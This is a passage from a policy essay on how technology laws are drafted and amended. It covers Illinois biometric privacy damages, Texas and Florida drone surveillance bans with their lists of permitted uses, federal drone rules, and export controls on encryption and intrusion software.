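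The majority took the warning seriously but held that the wording left it no choice. It added that trial judges may award less than the listed sums, and it asked the legislature to look at the problem. White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, less than a thousandth of its own estimate. The estimate was a poor forecast of what a company would pay, but it gave plaintiffs leverage in negotiations because no defendant could be sure how much a judge would award. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* complains that plaintiffs' lawyers used the threat to inflate their demands. The firm defends companies in such suits, but plaintiffs' lawyers did have that incentive.

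### One recovery per person

The legislature responded with Senate Bill 2979, which passed the Senate 46 to 13 and the House 81 to 30 and took effect on 2 August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, for which the person can recover at most once. The same rule applies to repeated disclosure to the same recipient. The amendment also made clear that an electronic signature counts as a written release.

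Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the Union Pacific railroad made him scan his fingerprints when he entered and left its facilities. Shook, Hardy & Bacon put the number of scans at 1,500. Brandon Willis, whose employer used a biometric time clock, sued on behalf of a class of more than 2,800 people, according to Liljestrand (2026), *A Significant Win For Illinois Businesses*. The third row below assumes 100 scans for each of 2,800 workers, or ten weeks of clocking in and out.

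| Claim | Every scan counts | One recovery per person |
|---|---|---|
| Clay, 1,500 scans, negligent company | $1.5 million | $1,000 |
| Clay, 1,500 scans, reckless company | $7.5 million | $5,000 |
| 2,800 workers, 100 scans each, reckless company | $1.4 billion | $14 million |

The right-hand column slightly simplifies the cap, which applies separately to each method and each recipient. A worker who moved from a fingerprint clock to a face scanner could therefore claim for both. The cap also covers only collection and disclosure, not the duty to publish a destruction schedule or the ban on sales.

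The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5836* would have exempted internet dating services, and its *HB5635* would have given companies 30 days to correct a violation, but the amended act includes neither change. The votes suggest that the per-scan count was closer to unintended coverage than to a lost political fight. Nothing in the 2008 findings suggests that anyone wanted separate damages for each shift, and in 2024 the legislature removed the per-scan count and kept the rest of the act. The amendment drew more opposing votes than the repairs in Michigan, San Francisco and California.

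### The fight over pending cases

The amendment does not mention pending suits, and federal trial judges in Chicago disagreed about whether it applied to them. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Weighs in on Critical BIPA Retroactivity Question* (2026) recounts that Judge Elaine Bucklo first applied the cap to a pending case, treating the amendment as a clarification of the old law, then reversed herself after other judges had ruled the other way. Judge Georgia Alexakis held that the amendment changed the definition of a violation and so could apply only to later conduct.

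When an Illinois amendment doesn't say whether it applies to pending cases, changes to people's rights and duties apply only to the future, while changes to procedure, including remedies, also apply to pending cases. At the argument in February 2026, one judge remarked that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change", according to Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*. On 1 April the Seventh Circuit ruled that the amendment changed a remedy, because the legislature had put the new text in the section on damages and left the section on companies' duties unchanged. The court also took the words "at most" to suggest that a plaintiff with thousands of scans might get less than the full $5,000.

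The amendment's wording gave Judge Alexakis some support, since it states that the company "has committed a single violation". But the Seventh Circuit had the stronger argument about the amendment's effect, because companies had to obtain the same consent before and after August 2024, and only the damages for failing to obtain it changed.

The ruling is a prediction of what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide. It does not bind state courts, several of which had refused to apply the cap to older suits. No Illinois appellate court had addressed the question at the time, according to Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*, and none appears to have done so since. The ruling may also push some cases into state court. Federal courts can hear most individual suits under state law only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and class actions usually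 need more than $5 million. If each person can recover only once, for up to $5,000, Clay's claim falls far short of the first figure, and a class of fewer than 1,000 people cannot reach the second. If a company moves such a suit to federal court to benefit from *Clay*, the judge may have to send it back.

### What the amendment left alone

The act's list of identifiers has the same wording today as in a 2017 copy. The consent duty is also the same, and people can still sue without any injury beyond the violation. The *Cothron* rule on timing still seems to apply, because the Seventh Circuit found that the amendment did not change when a claim arises. If so, each scan still starts a new five-year deadline, and White Castle would still lose its argument that Cothron sued too late.

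Damages can be very large even when each person can recover only once. In 2022 a jury found that the BNSF railroad had violated the act 45,600 times, once for each truck driver it had scanned, and the judge awarded $228 million at $5,000 a driver. The judge later set the award aside because damages are discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million. The 2024 cap would not have reduced the original award. Two years after the amendment, Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, put Apple's exposure at $32.5 billion, which at $5,000 a person would mean 6.5 million people. The cap most helped employers with modest workforces and many scans per worker, but a company with millions of users can still owe damages for each of them.

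The courts have not used the act's exemptions to narrow it either. Union Pacific argued that its contracts with public bodies exempted it from the act entirely. On 30 September 2026, in a second truckers' suit, the Seventh Circuit read the contractor exemption to cover only scans made in the course of the government work (Bilyk, 2026, *Truck drivers' class action against Union Pacific proceeds*). That reading makes sense, because otherwise one small public contract would exempt a company's entire business.

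### Texas and Washington

Texas protects almost the same identifiers as Illinois, under a law that dates in its present form from 2009. It requires notice and consent, though not in writing, to capture them for a commercial purpose. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Washington's narrower 2017 act regulates entering identifiers in a database for a commercial purpose, a term defined so tightly that the act mainly covers passing the data on for unrelated marketing. It also excludes data generated from photographs, whereas Illinois judges had to decide whether their state's law covered such data.

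| | Illinois | Texas | Washington (2017 act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Any | Commercial | Mainly unrelated marketing |
| Fingerprint time clock | Covered | Probably covered | Outside |
| Faceprints from photographs | Covered, on most judges' reading | Covered, on the attorney general's reading | Outside |
| Who can sue | Anyone aggrieved | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Texas's penalty is five times Illinois's highest, yet Texas employers did not face a wave of time-clock suits. The attorney general brought the first case under the law in 2022, against Meta over Facebook's photo tagging, and Meta settled it for $1.4 billion in 2024, more than twice what it had paid in Illinois. A state with a single enforcer can keep a broad definition and a large penalty without burdening small firms, because the enforcer chooses whom to sue. But the enforcer may sue no one, as happened in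 Texas for over a decade. Washington's purpose limit protects small firms whoever is in office, but it does not cover photo tagging or face databases. The state partly closed that gap in 2023 with a health-data law that covers biometric data and lets consumers sue.

### Whether the law worked as meant

Privacy groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and EFF, supported the boy's side in *Rosenbach*, and their case for the act goes beyond fingerprints. Because the act covers a list of measurements regardless of purpose, it applied to products that nobody was selling in 2008, such as the face-search service that Clearview AI built from billions of photographs collected from the internet. The ACLU sued under the Illinois act, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States. Washington's 2017 act,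 which excludes photographs, would not have covered Clearview. Judge Rosenstengel credited the Illinois legislature with "foresight" in the Apple ruling.

This argument strongly supports the definition and the right to sue, but it gives little support for counting damages per scan. Facebook and Clearview both settled before *Cothron*, when it was still unclear whether damages were counted per scan or per person, so the threat of suits was already effective against the companies that most worried the advocates.

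The definition also causes problems that the cap does not fix. Sony does not sell its robot dog in Illinois, because the dog recognises the faces of people it knows. The act requires a written release from each person whose biometric data is collected. A worker can sign one before using a time clock, but a robot dog may also scan its owner's visitors, and Apple has no dealings with most of the people in its customers' photographs. A rule that let such products keep faceprints on the device, where the maker cannot reach them, would solve much of this. The Samsung ruling goes some way toward such a rule without any change in the statute.

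## Drone bans with lists of permitted uses

Illinois put the same duties on every company that collects fingerprints, whatever its reason. In 2013 Texas instead made it an offence to take pictures with a drone, then listed the people and purposes it would allow. Legislators who write a law this way have to foresee every harmless use. Anyone whose use they overlook or refuse to exempt has to argue that the ban itself doesn't cover it.

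### The offence and the ladder

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 912* (2013), which became chapter 423 of the state's Government Code, makes it a crime to use an unmanned aircraft to capture an image of a person or of private land "with the intent to conduct surveillance" on that person or land. The act counts recordings of sound, heat and odour as images, but it does not define surveillance.

Taking such an image is a minor offence with a maximum fine of $500, according to the House Research Organization's *Prohibiting capture of certain images within 25 miles of border by drones* (2017). Publishing it can mean up to 180 days in jail. Each image is a separate offence. The landowner or tenant can also sue for $5,000, or for $10,000 if the photographer published the image. These civil penalties cover all the images from one episode, so they don't multiply as penalties did in Illinois. The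 version of *H.B. No. 912* that Representative Lance Gooden introduced, however, set a civil penalty of $1,000 per image, so a flight that produced 200 photographs could have led to a $200,000 penalty.

The offence depends on the use of a drone. A neighbour who takes pictures from a ladder with a long lens, or a photographer who leans out of a helicopter, does not violate chapter 423, even if he means to spy on the person below. When news photographers challenged the law, the state's lawyers offered helicopters as the alternative, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2022).

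There is a reasonable case for singling out drones. Hiring a helicopter is expensive, and a man on a ladder is easy to see, so cost and embarrassment limit spying by those means. A federal appeals court made a similar point in October 2023, in a passage quoted in *No Suit About No Fly* on the legal blog 600 Camp. Drones are small and silent, the court wrote, and reach angles that no ordinary "photographer, snoop, or voyeur" could. Drone use is therefore a proxy for intrusive photography, but a poor one in some cases, such as when a drone hovers over a flooded highway or a man looks into a bedroom from a ladder.

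### From six defences to nineteen permitted uses

Gooden's draft banned every drone image taken without the landowner's express consent, whether or not the drone was used for surveillance. It offered six defences, including warrants, rescue, border enforcement and pictures of public land. In 2013 the TCJL, a business lobby, reported that broadcasters, press photographers and the Texas Press Association had opposed the bill on free-speech grounds at its committee hearing, and that drone companies had warned it could chill their industry. The TCJL and its allies were already working with Gooden on changes.

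The final act had the surveillance test and 19 permitted uses. Near the end of the session, the Texas House of Representatives (2013) suspended its rules to let negotiators from the two chambers rewrite the list, including parts on which the chambers already agreed. The House approved the result 140 to 4 and the Senate 26 to 5.

Twelve of the 19 entries depended on the place or purpose of the flight. Anyone could film with the consent of the owner or occupier, under a warrant, over public land, at the scene of a chemical spill, to put out a fire or to rescue someone. Anyone could also film in a public place from no higher than eight feet, without magnification. The other seven entries named the user: public universities, the US military, electric and gas utilities, the police (twice), licensed real estate brokers and pipeline operators. Press representatives had testified, but the legislators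 heard their objection and passed the bill without a press exemption, so this was contested coverage in the terms used for San Francisco's phones.

Several entries permit things the offence does not seem to forbid. Pipeline operators may film their pipelines only "without the intent to conduct surveillance", but filming without that intent is not an offence anyway. A broker who photographs a house to sell it is not spying on anyone in the usual sense. Such entries would have made sense in Gooden's draft, which banned nearly everything, but they are odd in an act that covers only surveillance.

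Exemptions can also hurt the people they leave out. A police officer may reason that if a broker needed an exemption, "surveillance" must include almost any deliberate picture, so anyone who takes one without an exemption is breaking the law. Each new exemption strengthens that inference, so adding a harmless use to the list can leave unlisted users slightly worse off.

### What later sessions added

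The Texas Legislature's *Use of Unmanned Aircraft* gives the chapter's current text and amendment history, which show how the list of permitted uses changed. The third column gives the number of permitted uses limited to a named kind of user.

| Year | Entries | Named users only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 19 | 7 | Original list |
| 2015 | 21 | 9 | Surveyors and engineers added; private universities join public ones |
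| 2017 | 21 | 10 | Insurers added; telecoms companies join utilities; open border entry removed |
| 2023 | 21 | 10 | Texas's own military forces join the US military |
| 2025 | 21 | 10 | No change to the list; new rules for police reports on drone use |

All the growth was in entries for named users. The only entry the legislature removed was one that anybody could use.

Texas expanded its list of permitted uses in 2015 in response to requests for more licensed professions and more universities. The Texas House Licensing & Administrative Procedures Committee's *Bill Analysis* attributes these requests to unnamed "interested parties". Until then, the law had protected professors at public universities who filmed private land for research, but not those at private universities such as Rice.

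The 2017 act began as a correction to the 2013 act. Gooden's draft of the earlier act had allowed filming within 25 miles of the border "for the sole purpose of enforcing border laws". The final version kept the distance but dropped the purpose, so anyone could use a drone to spy on people who lived near Mexico. In the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2017), the sponsor, Senator Judith Zaffirini, called this odd and noted that it exposed more than a million Texans. The mistake left the ban too narrow for four years, until the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 840* (2017) limited the border exemption to the police and their contractors.

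A House committee then added telecoms companies and insurers to Zaffirini's bill. The House Research Organization lists no witnesses for the bill. Another bill in the same session would have permitted images connected with drone deliveries. Texas Action, which scores legislation, lists AT&T Texas and two insurance organisations among that bill's supporters. LegiScan's *TX SB838* (2017) shows that it passed the Senate 31 to 0 and died in the House. Telecoms companies and insurers still gained entries in the list of permitted uses through Zaffirini's bill, but delivery companies did not.

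### Journalists without an entry

In July 2018 Guillermo Calzada, a video journalist for the San Antonio Express-News, flew a drone near an apartment fire in San Marcos, Texas. A federal agent called the police. An officer told Calzada that he had broken state law by taking the pictures and would break it again by publishing them, though she did not cite him. The law's list of permitted uses covers filming a fire only in order to put it out, but Calzada could have relied on its exemption for spills if the building had been leaking chemicals.

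Newspapers reacted more strongly than the police. The Dallas Morning News adopted a policy against drone photographs. Brandon Wade, a freelancer, estimated that he lost $7,200 when a newspaper turned down his request to use a drone on one assignment, according to an earlier order in the same case, *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2020). Another paper refused his pictures of a community garden once it learned he had taken them with a drone. Joseph Pappalardo, a reporter, stopped flying drones in Texas after a manager told him the company would not pay for his legal defence. He missed stories on Hurricane Harvey, house fires and the clearing of homeless camps.

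The state's public safety department and highway patrol had never enforced the law, which was about a decade old. The Hays County district attorney had brought one case, which his lawyer said concerned a man who secretly photographed his neighbour. The only known prosecution was therefore for the kind of conduct the law was written to stop. Journalists changed their behaviour because of the threat of prosecution, although none of them was prosecuted.

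Texas had also banned low flights over certain sites, starting with refineries, power plants and similar facilities in 2015 and adding prisons, animal feeding operations and stadiums with at least 30,000 seats in 2017. These bans apply up to 400 feet, and federal rules generally keep drones below that height, so no legal height remained. The bans exempted flights for a "commercial purpose" that complied with federal rules, but nobody defined the phrase, and the photographers alleged that officials often took it to exclude news. An owner's consent also makes a flight legal, so the subject of a story can choose who films it. The Texas Rangers baseball team refused a newspaper's request to film its new ballpark, then hired Wade to film the construction for publicity.

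### Two readings of the same list

Pappalardo and two press associations sued in 2019. In March 2022 the federal district court in Austin ruled for them on both sets of provisions. The court reasoned that an official has to look at what a picture shows, such as a private house or a public park, to know whether it is illegal. It added that the list favours some speakers over others, since a professor could lawfully take a picture that it would be a crime for a journalist to take. American courts apply their most demanding test to laws that sort speech by content or speaker, and the state could not meet it. The court barred the three officials in the suit from enforcing the law. According to the photographers' lawyers, the Dallas Morning News then dropped its policy and Pappalardo flew again, which is good evidence that the law had kept them from flying.

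The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed the ruling in October 2023. After a partial rehearing (Mealey's, *5th Circuit*, 2024), it replaced its opinion in January 2024 but kept the result. Willett (2024) wrote for the court in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* that the no-fly rules restrict flight, not speech. He applied intermediate scrutiny to the surveillance ban, which asks whether a law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than it needs to. In the first opinion, reproduced in Justia's *National Press v. McCraw* (2023), the court reasoned that the ban regulates how a picture is taken, not its content.

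The argument that the law regulates only the means of taking pictures answers the district court's point about content better than its point about speakers. A ban on all drone photography would regulate only the means, but chapter 423 allows drone photography by an insurer's employee or a professor and denies it to a reporter. The appeals court also wrote that the law bars only surveillance that "could not be achieved through ordinary means". The exemption for pictures taken from eight feet or lower partly supports this, but the statute has no general exception for a view that someone could also get from a rooftop or a hill.

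The court rejected a challenge to the law as a whole, but a journalist charged under it can still argue that it is unconstitutional in that particular case. The court did not decide whether the undefined word "surveillance" makes the law too vague, because the plaintiffs faced no charges and so could not raise the question. It also held that they could not sue officials to stop landowners from suing under the civil provision. These lawsuits may be the larger risk for a newspaper, since a landowner can claim $10,000 and legal fees without a prosecutor bringing charges.

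The suit against the state police chiefs failed because a federal court can block a state official from enforcing a law only if the official has shown some willingness to enforce it, and these officials never had. Their inaction did not reassure the newspapers. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Fifth Circuit Reverses Ruling on Texas Drone Law* (2024) advises journalists that they must again obey the whole law. Another commentary, *Fifth Circuit Shoots Down First Amendment and Preemption Arguments*, warns that the decision may encourage similar laws in other states.

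### Florida's general test

Florida's first drone law, also from 2013, restricted only the police. In 2015 the legislature extended it to private people, with a ban that resembles the Texas one but defines its coverage in more detail. Surveillance means observation clear enough to reveal details such as a person's identity, habits or movements, or a property's distinctive features. The ban applies only if the person filmed has not consented in writing and has a reasonable expectation of privacy. Florida presumes that expectation when people standing lawfully at ground level could not see the person.

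Florida's ban largely does not cover an apartment fire that is visible from the street, so a reporter needs no exemption to film one, but it does cover a fenced back garden. This visibility test matches the privacy interest that Texas says its own law protects, and it applies equally to reporters and real estate brokers.

Florida also has a list, but one of its entries covers uses that Texas lists separately. It allows any business or profession licensed by the state to use drones for work within the scope of its licence, except those that gather information about people, such as private investigators. A newly licensed profession qualifies without an amendment. Reporters are not licensed, so the entry doesn't cover them, and they still take a legal risk if they use a drone to see over a high fence for a story. Legislators amended the law again in 2020 and 2021, mainly to allow public bodies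 more uses, such as fighting wildfires and watching large crowds. Private users depended less on amendments than they did in Texas.

### The federal line between hobby and work

In 2012, when hobbyists mostly flew model planes at club fields, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" that met certain conditions. The aircraft had to be for recreation only, generally weigh no more than 55 pounds, and fly under the safety guidelines of a national hobby organisation. Camera drones soon became a mass-market toy, and many of their owners could claim the exemption, which Congress had written with club members in mind.

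In December 2015 the FAA required owners to register drones that weighed more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and less than 55 pounds. The lower limit came from a task force that estimated when a falling drone might kill someone. The task force assumed that an 80-joule blow to the head has a 30% chance of being fatal. A 250-gram object falling at 25 metres per second has a kinetic energy of ½ × 0.25 × 25², or about 78 joules.

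John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued without a lawyer over the FAA's registration rule for model aircraft, and in *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017) the federal appeals court in Washington struck it down. The FAA argued that federal law had always required owners to register aircraft and that the agency was only ending its leniency towards hobbyists. Judge Brett Kavanaugh replied that registration was a rule regarding model aircraft, a kind of rule Congress had forbidden in 2012, and that Congress was free to change the law. Congress restored registration less than seven months later, in the defence act of December 2017. In October 2018 it replaced the 2012 ban on such rules with a conditional exemption. Recreational flyers now have to pass a safety test, keep the drone in sight and generally stay below 400 feet. Congress also told the FAA to update these conditions periodically, so that they can change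 without a new statute.

The registration rule still depends on both weight and purpose. A child may fly a 249-gram drone for fun without registering it, but a broker who uses the same model to photograph a house must register. The drone would hit someone just as hard in either case, though people who fly for work probably fly more often and closer to strangers. Manufacturers noticed the weight limit, and in 2019 the Chinese company DJI launched a camera drone that weighed 249 grams. This helped safety by putting lighter drones in the air. It did not address privacy, however, because a 249-gram drone can film over a fence as well as a heavier one.

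### Foreign-made drones

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) imposed a broader ban with faster exemptions. Nearly every drone contains a radio, and companies need the FCC's authorisation to sell new radio equipment in the United States. The agency does not authorise anything on its Covered List, a register of equipment that security officials consider an unacceptable risk. Congress had ordered a security review of two Chinese makers, DJI and Autel, whose products would go on the list if the review took more than a year. On 22 December 2025 the FCC listed all new drone models made in any foreign country, along with critical components such as motors, batteries and cameras. Models already authorised could stay on sale.

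The ban covered drones from allied countries and American drones with foreign motors. The notice allowed the defence or homeland security department to clear products that posed no such risk, and the Pentagon quickly did so. On 7 January 2026 the FCC exempted drones and components already on the Pentagon's list of products approved for military buyers. It also exempted products that met the federal "Buy American" standard, which requires more than 65% of the cost of components to be domestic. Both exemptions originally ran until 1 January 2027.

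The fix took 16 days, compared with four years for the border mistake in Texas, because an agency could make it without a vote. The fix favoured companies that already sold to the military or built mostly at home. A French maker of farm drones with no military customers was no more dangerous than a maker on the Pentagon's list, but it still had to ask for clearance. The country of manufacture is a rough proxy for the risk that a hostile government could control a drone or collect its data. The exemptions separated products that officials had already checked from the rest.

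### What a list costs

A list of permitted uses works well for the people it names. A Texas surveyor can read one sentence and know that the flight is legal, without guessing how a judge will interpret "surveillance". A list also lets elected legislators decide which uses are legal, and it let Texas attach conditions suited to each user.

A list of permitted uses can leave people out. In Texas, licensed professions and large industries kept joining the list, but journalists never did, although they opposed the bill from the start and their association had some 400 newspapers. Texas could have exempted them on the condition it had already set for brokers, surveyors and engineers, whose entries apply only if no individual is identifiable in the image. That would have let Calzada film the fire. It would also have addressed the serious objection that anyone with a website can claim to be a reporter,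 so an exemption for "news" might have protected the man who photographed his neighbour. The entry for insurers doesn't even require that individuals be unidentifiable, so it is hard to explain by concern for privacy alone why insurers were listed and journalists were not.

Lists also go out of date. The Texas Legislature normally meets every two years, so a person with a new use may wait that long even if nobody objects, whereas the exemptions to the federal ban on breaking digital locks come up for review on a fixed schedule. No new private user has joined the Texas list since 2017. Drone deliveries began around Dallas even though the bill to permit their images had failed. The companies presumably rely on the argument that a drone looking for a driveway is not conducting surveillance. That argument is probably right, and a photographer at a fire could make it too, but a delivery company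 with its own lawyers can act on it more easily than a freelancer can. A definition of surveillance like Florida's would help both, and the legislature would not have to decide whom to add to the list.

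## Export controls on encryption and intrusion software

Agencies write most export controls and can revise them at any time, whereas Texas could add to its list of permitted drone users only when the legislature met. Even so, the controls on encryption and intrusion software took years to fix. Both define software by what it does. Encryption hides information, and an intrusion tool makes a computer run instructions that its owner never approved. Many ordinary programs do one or the other, so the early versions of these controls covered web browsers, antivirus software and security research along with the products that worried governments.

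### How an export control works

An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how go abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list of civilian items that also have military uses. An exporter looks up the item, then checks whether the country, the buyer or the intended use requires a licence. BIS's *License Exceptions* defines a licence exception as an authorisation to export under stated conditions, which allows a listed item to be exported without a licence. Sharing listed know-how with a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export, so the rules affect university laboratories.

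Most entries on the control lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that had 42 member states at the end of 2025, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Members approve changes to the lists by consensus, normally once a year, and then write them into their own laws. The arrangement is not a treaty, and *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) stresses how much discretion this leaves members, since none can veto another's sale.

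### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996, American law put most encryption software on the Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, and exporters had to apply to the State Department for a license. The entry covered products that could keep information secret. It exempted some narrow uses, including cash machines, but not the general-purpose software that bank customers ran on their own computers.

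In practice, a product's chances of export approval depended on the strength of its encryption. An encryption key is a string of bits, and an eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra bit doubles the work. The State Department readily approved products with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a message protected by the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two larger computers. A 56-bit key would have taken the same machines about 1,400 years to break.

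Key length is a good indicator of how hard a message is to read but a poor indicator of whether its sender is dangerous, since a shopper's card number needs as much protection as a spy's report. The controls covered browsers deliberately, though this was contested, because the intelligence agencies read foreign messages and wanted to keep strong encryption out of ordinary products abroad.

The control also applied to source code. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but not of a floppy disk containing source code printed in the book. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, was under federal investigation from 1993 to 1996 for exporting munitions without a licence (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014, *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security*).

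Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish a short encryption program called Snuffle. Officials told him it was a munition. Snuffle's few lines of code turned a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of a file and needed no licence, into a controlled product that could keep messages secret. Bernstein sued in 1995 with help from EFF.

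### The move to Commerce and the end of the strength limits

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. The order stated that the government controlled encryption software for what it could do, not for any information it conveyed, which anticipated Bernstein's argument that source code is speech. The restrictions themselves changed little at first. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key.

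From 1997, an export browser could switch to 128-bit keys when it connected to an approved bank's server. A customer in Paris could check a bank balance with strong encryption but had only weak encryption when buying a book on the same computer. The exemption helped only the users officials had thought of. By July 1998 even the 56-bit limit looked weak, because EFF had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

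In *Bernstein v. United States* a federal judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before speaking. She extended the ruling to the Commerce Department's rules in 1997. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed, two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers explain ideas to each other in source code, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion without a firm deadline or proper court review. The dissenting judge thought that a rule on exporting encryption code is not aimed at expression, because people use the code mainly to make machines work. That autumn the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

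The new rules of January 2000 let companies export retail encryption products of any strength after a single technical review, except to embargoed countries. Authors could put encryption source code online if they notified the government. Officials still reviewed sales of strong non-retail products to foreign governments. The government relaxed the controls more because it had lost the fight over them than because it had discovered a mistake. Foreign companies already sold strong encryption, so the controls cost American firms sales without keeping the technology from foreign buyers. *Bernstein* added pressure but never produced a final ruling on whether the controls were constitutional.

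In March 2015, 15 years after American firms became free to ship strong encryption, many servers still accepted the old export-strength keys. That month researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that tricked browsers and websites into using these keys. The researchers could break one in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing.

### Two notes that release ordinary products

Wassenaar members made the more durable fix by adding two notes to the encryption entry. They adopted one of these, the mass-market note, in December 1998. The *Guide to New US Encryption Export Regulations*, a web page by the training firm Learn Export Compliance, quotes the note's conditions. Shops or websites must sell the product to the public without restriction, users must not be able to change its encryption easily, and buyers must be able to install it without much help from the supplier. Originally, the note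 exempted only products with keys of up to 64 bits. In June 2002 BIS's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* extended it to keys of any length.

The other note concerns a product's primary function. Wassenaar members agreed on it in December 2009, and BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) brought it into American law the following June. Until then the list had excluded some harmless products by category, such as goods designed for medical use in the BIS text of 2008. The 2009 note excluded any product whose primary function was something other than security, computing or communication, including products not yet invented. BIS later moved the test into the entry itself and reworded it, without changing its scope.

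The entry still applies only to products with keys longer than 56 bits, but almost every current product has longer keys, so the threshold no longer separates strong products from weak ones. Whether a product is controlled now depends almost entirely on the notes.

### Three products under the current tests

The table applies the American tests in sequence to a phone, a vending machine that reports over an encrypted link when it runs out of drinks, and a large virtual private network (VPN) gateway. A VPN gateway is a device that encrypts traffic between a company's network and staff working elsewhere.

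| Question | Phone | Vending machine | VPN gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it keep data secret with a key longer than 56 bits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is its main function security, computing or communication? | Yes | No, so it is released | Yes |
| Is it a mass-market product? | Yes, so it is released from the strict controls | Not needed | No |
| What remains to be done? | Classify it and avoid embargoed destinations | Nothing under the encryption entry | Ask BIS to classify it, report sales, check the buyer |

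The phone has the broadest functions of the three but easily qualifies as a mass-market item, because it is an ordinary retail product whose owner sets it up alone and cannot readily replace its encryption. Once the maker or BIS has classified it as one, the encryption and national-security controls no longer apply, and it can go to most countries without a licence.

The vending machine example comes from BIS. BIS's *5A002 a.1-a.5* describes a primary function as one that does not exist to support other functions, and the machine's encryption only helps it sell drinks, so encryption is not a primary function. A web browser built into an exercise bike does not support exercise, so the exporter has to assess the browser as if it were a separate product. A mass-market browser would not be controlled, so the bike would not be either. If the maker built in a specialised encryption component that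 shops did not sell, the whole bike could be covered.

The VPN gateway goes through more steps. Under BIS's *Network infrastructure*, a gateway with keys longer than 80 bits counts as network infrastructure if it can encrypt at least 250 megabits of traffic a second. Mass-market treatment is not available for such equipment. BIS's *License Exception ENC* sets out the conditions for exporting it without a licence:

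- The maker submits a classification request with technical details.
- It can then ship at once to a list of mostly allied countries, but must wait 30 days before shipping elsewhere.
- Outside the listed countries, it may sell to private buyers and to "less-sensitive" government agencies, but not to embargoed countries.
- It reports its sales twice a year.

A defence ministry in a country outside the allied list therefore needs a licence for a product that a private company in the same city can buy without one. Basing the licence requirement on the buyer as well as the technology targets the concern fairly well. The 250-megabit threshold is less convincing, since many home fibre connections are already faster. BIS also describes the equipment as typically operated by businesses, governments and telecoms companies, and that description matters more than the threshold as home equipment gets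 faster.

Under the primary-function test, the controls cover a general chat app but not an app for discussing a repair with a car mechanic. They cover a laptop but not a child's laptop that connects only to a site for literacy lessons. Exporters can usually predict whether a product is covered, because that depends on features the maker chose.

In September 2015, India published a draft national encryption policy that would have required businesses and citizens to keep a plain-text copy of whatever they encrypted for 90 days, in case the police asked for it. Phones encrypt messages automatically, so the duty would have covered most people who used a messaging app. After protests, the government exempted "mass use" products such as WhatsApp and the encryption used in online banking and shopping, then withdrew the whole draft within about a day. The exemption resembled the Wassenaar mass-market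 note, but people using any other encryption would still have had to keep readable copies, which defeats much of the purpose of encrypting.

### A control on hacking tools

Human-rights groups, rather than intelligence agencies, pressed for the second control, on intrusion software. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) recounts that the Arab Spring revealed how repressive governments used Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other Wassenaar members to add "intrusion software" to the control lists.

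The definition of intrusion software covers software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection" by monitoring tools, or to defeat a computer's protective measures. The software must also extract or change data, or alter a program's "standard execution path" so that it runs instructions from outside. A note excludes debuggers and some other programming tools.

The members defined intrusion software but restricted exports only of the systems and programs specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it, and of the know-how for developing it. For example, FinFisher is a surveillance product marketed to secret police agencies. The program that hides on a victim's laptop is intrusion software and needs no licence, but the system an officer uses to install and control it needs one.

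The members apparently hoped this would let researchers exchange samples of malicious code. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security, a law and policy site, that they wanted to curb systems like FinFisher, not the exploits that researchers use. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its author never intended. Just Security accepted this account but doubted that the text achieved that aim, and asked whether a single line of code that installs a hidden program would count as a delivery tool.

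### What the definition caught

Bratus and colleagues argued that the definition describes common techniques and treats them as intrusion, which is only one of their possible uses. Antivirus products, remote-management software and operating systems all alter the execution path of other programs. Microsoft's Detours library is designed to do this. Programmers use it to monitor software and to repair it while it runs, and criminals also use it.

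The exclusion for debuggers did not solve this. In an earlier version of the article, Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014) pointed out that the exclusion names whole products, not the parts programmers build them from. The part of a debugger that interrupts another program could count as intrusion software if someone distributed it separately. Florida's arcades had a similar problem with an exemption written for one form of a product.

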